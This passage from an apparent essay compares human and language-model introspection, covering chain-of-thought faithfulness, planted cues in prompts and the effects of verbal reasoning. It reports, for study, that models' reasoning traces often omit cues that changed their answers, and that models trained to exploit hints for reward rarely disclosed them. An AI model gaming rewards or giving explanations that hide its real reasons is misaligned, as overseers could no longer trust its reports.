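These figures are not directly comparable with the human ones. The models described implanted preferences and could not look back at their choices. They received one score across all the attributes and imaginary people, whereas the human score was an average of each person's own correlation. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught the models something about Macbeth that they could use both to choose for him and to describe him, without inspecting how they chose.

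Models have passed a version of the observer test too. In *Looking Inward*, Long, Perez and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, and trained other models to predict the same behaviour. The models predicted themselves better than the others did, but only on simple tasks. As Plunkett and colleagues point out, a model could do this by silently working out its response and then describing it. That would be a kind of self-knowledge, but it wouldn't include knowing why the model gave that response.

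### Comparing like with like

Much of the disagreement about whether models explain themselves worse than people comes from comparing a model's reasoning trace with an explanation a person gives afterwards. The table instead pairs the nearest equivalents.

| What researchers compare | People | Models | Why the match is imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue in the room and cue in the prompt | Under a third mentioned Maier's moving cord | Roughly 25–90% of traces mentioned a cue that had changed the answer, depending on the model and the judge | Maier asked afterwards, while models wrote their traces before answering |
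| Speech during the task and chain of thought | Thinking aloud has little effect on performance | A trace often changes the answer to a hard problem | People can think without speaking, while a model may need the text |
| Explanation afterwards and later self-explanation | "My mother uses Tide" | Claude described carrying the one | A person may remember part of the process |
| Swapped choice | People noticed 9–13% at the time | Nine of 15 models noticed at least 98.5% | Models could reread their choice |
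| Reported decision weights | Average correlation of 0.57–0.86 | 0.50–0.54, or about 0.75 after training | The models' preferences were implanted |

The first row is the comparison people most often have in mind, but its two sides are not closely matched. For a fairer test, researchers could ask people to think aloud while working on Maier's problem and count how many mentioned the cord before solving it. Or they could ask models for their reasons only after the models had answered. Models' final answers mention planted cues far less often than their traces do, so this second test would probably make models look more like Maier's participants.

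Reasoning in words also makes people and language models worse at some of the same tasks, or did in 2024. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, chose six kinds of task that people do worse when they think in words. One was to learn an artificial grammar from 15 made-up words and decide whether a new word followed it. People can often do this without being able to state the rules, and some studies find that trying to put the rules into words makes them worse at it. GPT-4o's accuracy on this task fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it wrote out its reasoning. Written reasoning also made models worse at recognising faces and at learning labels with exceptions to a general rule.

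On the other three tasks, written reasoning helped or made little difference. It helped on a task that required weighing many features at once, which overloads people's memory, because a model could keep all the features in its context. Liu and colleagues had predicted this split because they expected models to share the limits of language but not those of human memory. Even on the grammar task, though, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well with written reasoning as without it. The models are two years old, so the results are weak evidence about those of late 2026.

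### Where the parallel fails

Researchers value thinking aloud as a record because it appears not to change how people think. A chain of thought, by contrast, is useful because it can change the answer directly. People sometimes use speech or notes this way, as in long multiplication, but most of their working memory is in their heads. A false line in a trace can therefore affect what follows, unlike a person's false account of a decision, which is usually separate from the decision itself.

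Researchers can also edit a trace and run the model again from the same point, as they did when they deleted paragraphs in four-in-a-row. Psychologists can't return one of Maier's participants to the moment before the cord moved, so they usually have to compare groups. They can then show that a hint helped people on average, but not which of them needed it. Johansson and colleagues saw their card trick as a way around this problem, because it reveals a false reason in an individual. Researchers can ask a model the same question with and without the cue. Unfaithful explanations are so well documented in models partly because they are much easier to catch there.

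Training rewards have no exact human equivalent either. People also learn which reasons others accept, and if Mercier and Sperber are right, reasons serve mainly to persuade others. But developers can quickly make a model's explanations more or less accurate. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward hardly ever mentioned them, while Plunkett and colleagues made models' reports much more accurate with 50 examples. Petitmengin's guided interviews are the closest human equivalent to Plunkett's method, but they help with only one decision at a time.
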